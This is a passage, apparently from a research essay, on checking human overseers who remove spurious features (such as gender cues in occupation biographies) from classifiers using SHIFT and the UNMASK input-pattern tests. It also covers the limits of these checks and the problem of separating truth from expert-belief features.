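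The method has gaps, including for gender, the cue that matters most in the biographies. In a collection of online comments, its patterns covered six of eight identity groups but missed "male" and "female". An early screening step looks for texts that contain the pattern but have a different label, and the SHIFT training set had no such texts for gender. The method also can't find cues that a short piece of code can't detect, such as topic or style.

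Edits can change the correct label, though 94 of 100 accepted edits in an audit preserved it. An edit may also change other properties of the text, and when it removes several patterns together, the measured effect is only an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

Even a confirmed cue may carry some of the signal. One repair based on these patterns left the model more accurate on harmless comments, but less accurate on toxic ones, than the same repair based on single words. This held for comments about each of the eight identity groups.

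An overseer who deletes features inside a model could combine this with *UNMASK*'s tests of patterns in the input. After deleting the gender features, the overseer could change "she" to "he" in nurses' biographies and see whether the classifier's answers change. The edited texts would stand in for biographies of male nurses when she has no real ones, though she would also need to edit first names and other traces of gender.

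### Would anyone who could run these checks still need an overseer?

If a developer has enough examples that separate the cue from the signal to check the overseer's choices, the developer can largely do without her. For instance, a developer with hundreds of labelled examples of male nurses and female professors can retrain the classifier on them. In the bird experiment, retraining the last layer worked better than deleting features. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where such examples don't exist.

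A developer can use planted features to measure an overseer's error rates on tasks where the answers are known, and then rely on her judgment in a task where they aren't. This is less reliable than testing her on the real task, but such a test may not be possible.

The checks also depend on human judgement. Somebody still has to decide whether a cue that *UNMASK* confirms belongs to the task, and Cinelli and Hazlett leave it to experts to judge whether a strong enough hidden variable is plausible.

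The objection is harder to answer for Marks's two classifiers, one for truth and one for what smart humans believe, because nobody can label the examples that would separate them. A developer could simulate the problem with old scientific questions that experts got wrong, giving the overseer only the evidence available at the time. If she could tell the truth feature from the expert-belief feature, that would be some reason to trust her on open questions. This would only hold if the model represented truth and belief in the same way for both kinds of question, and nobody could check that in advance.
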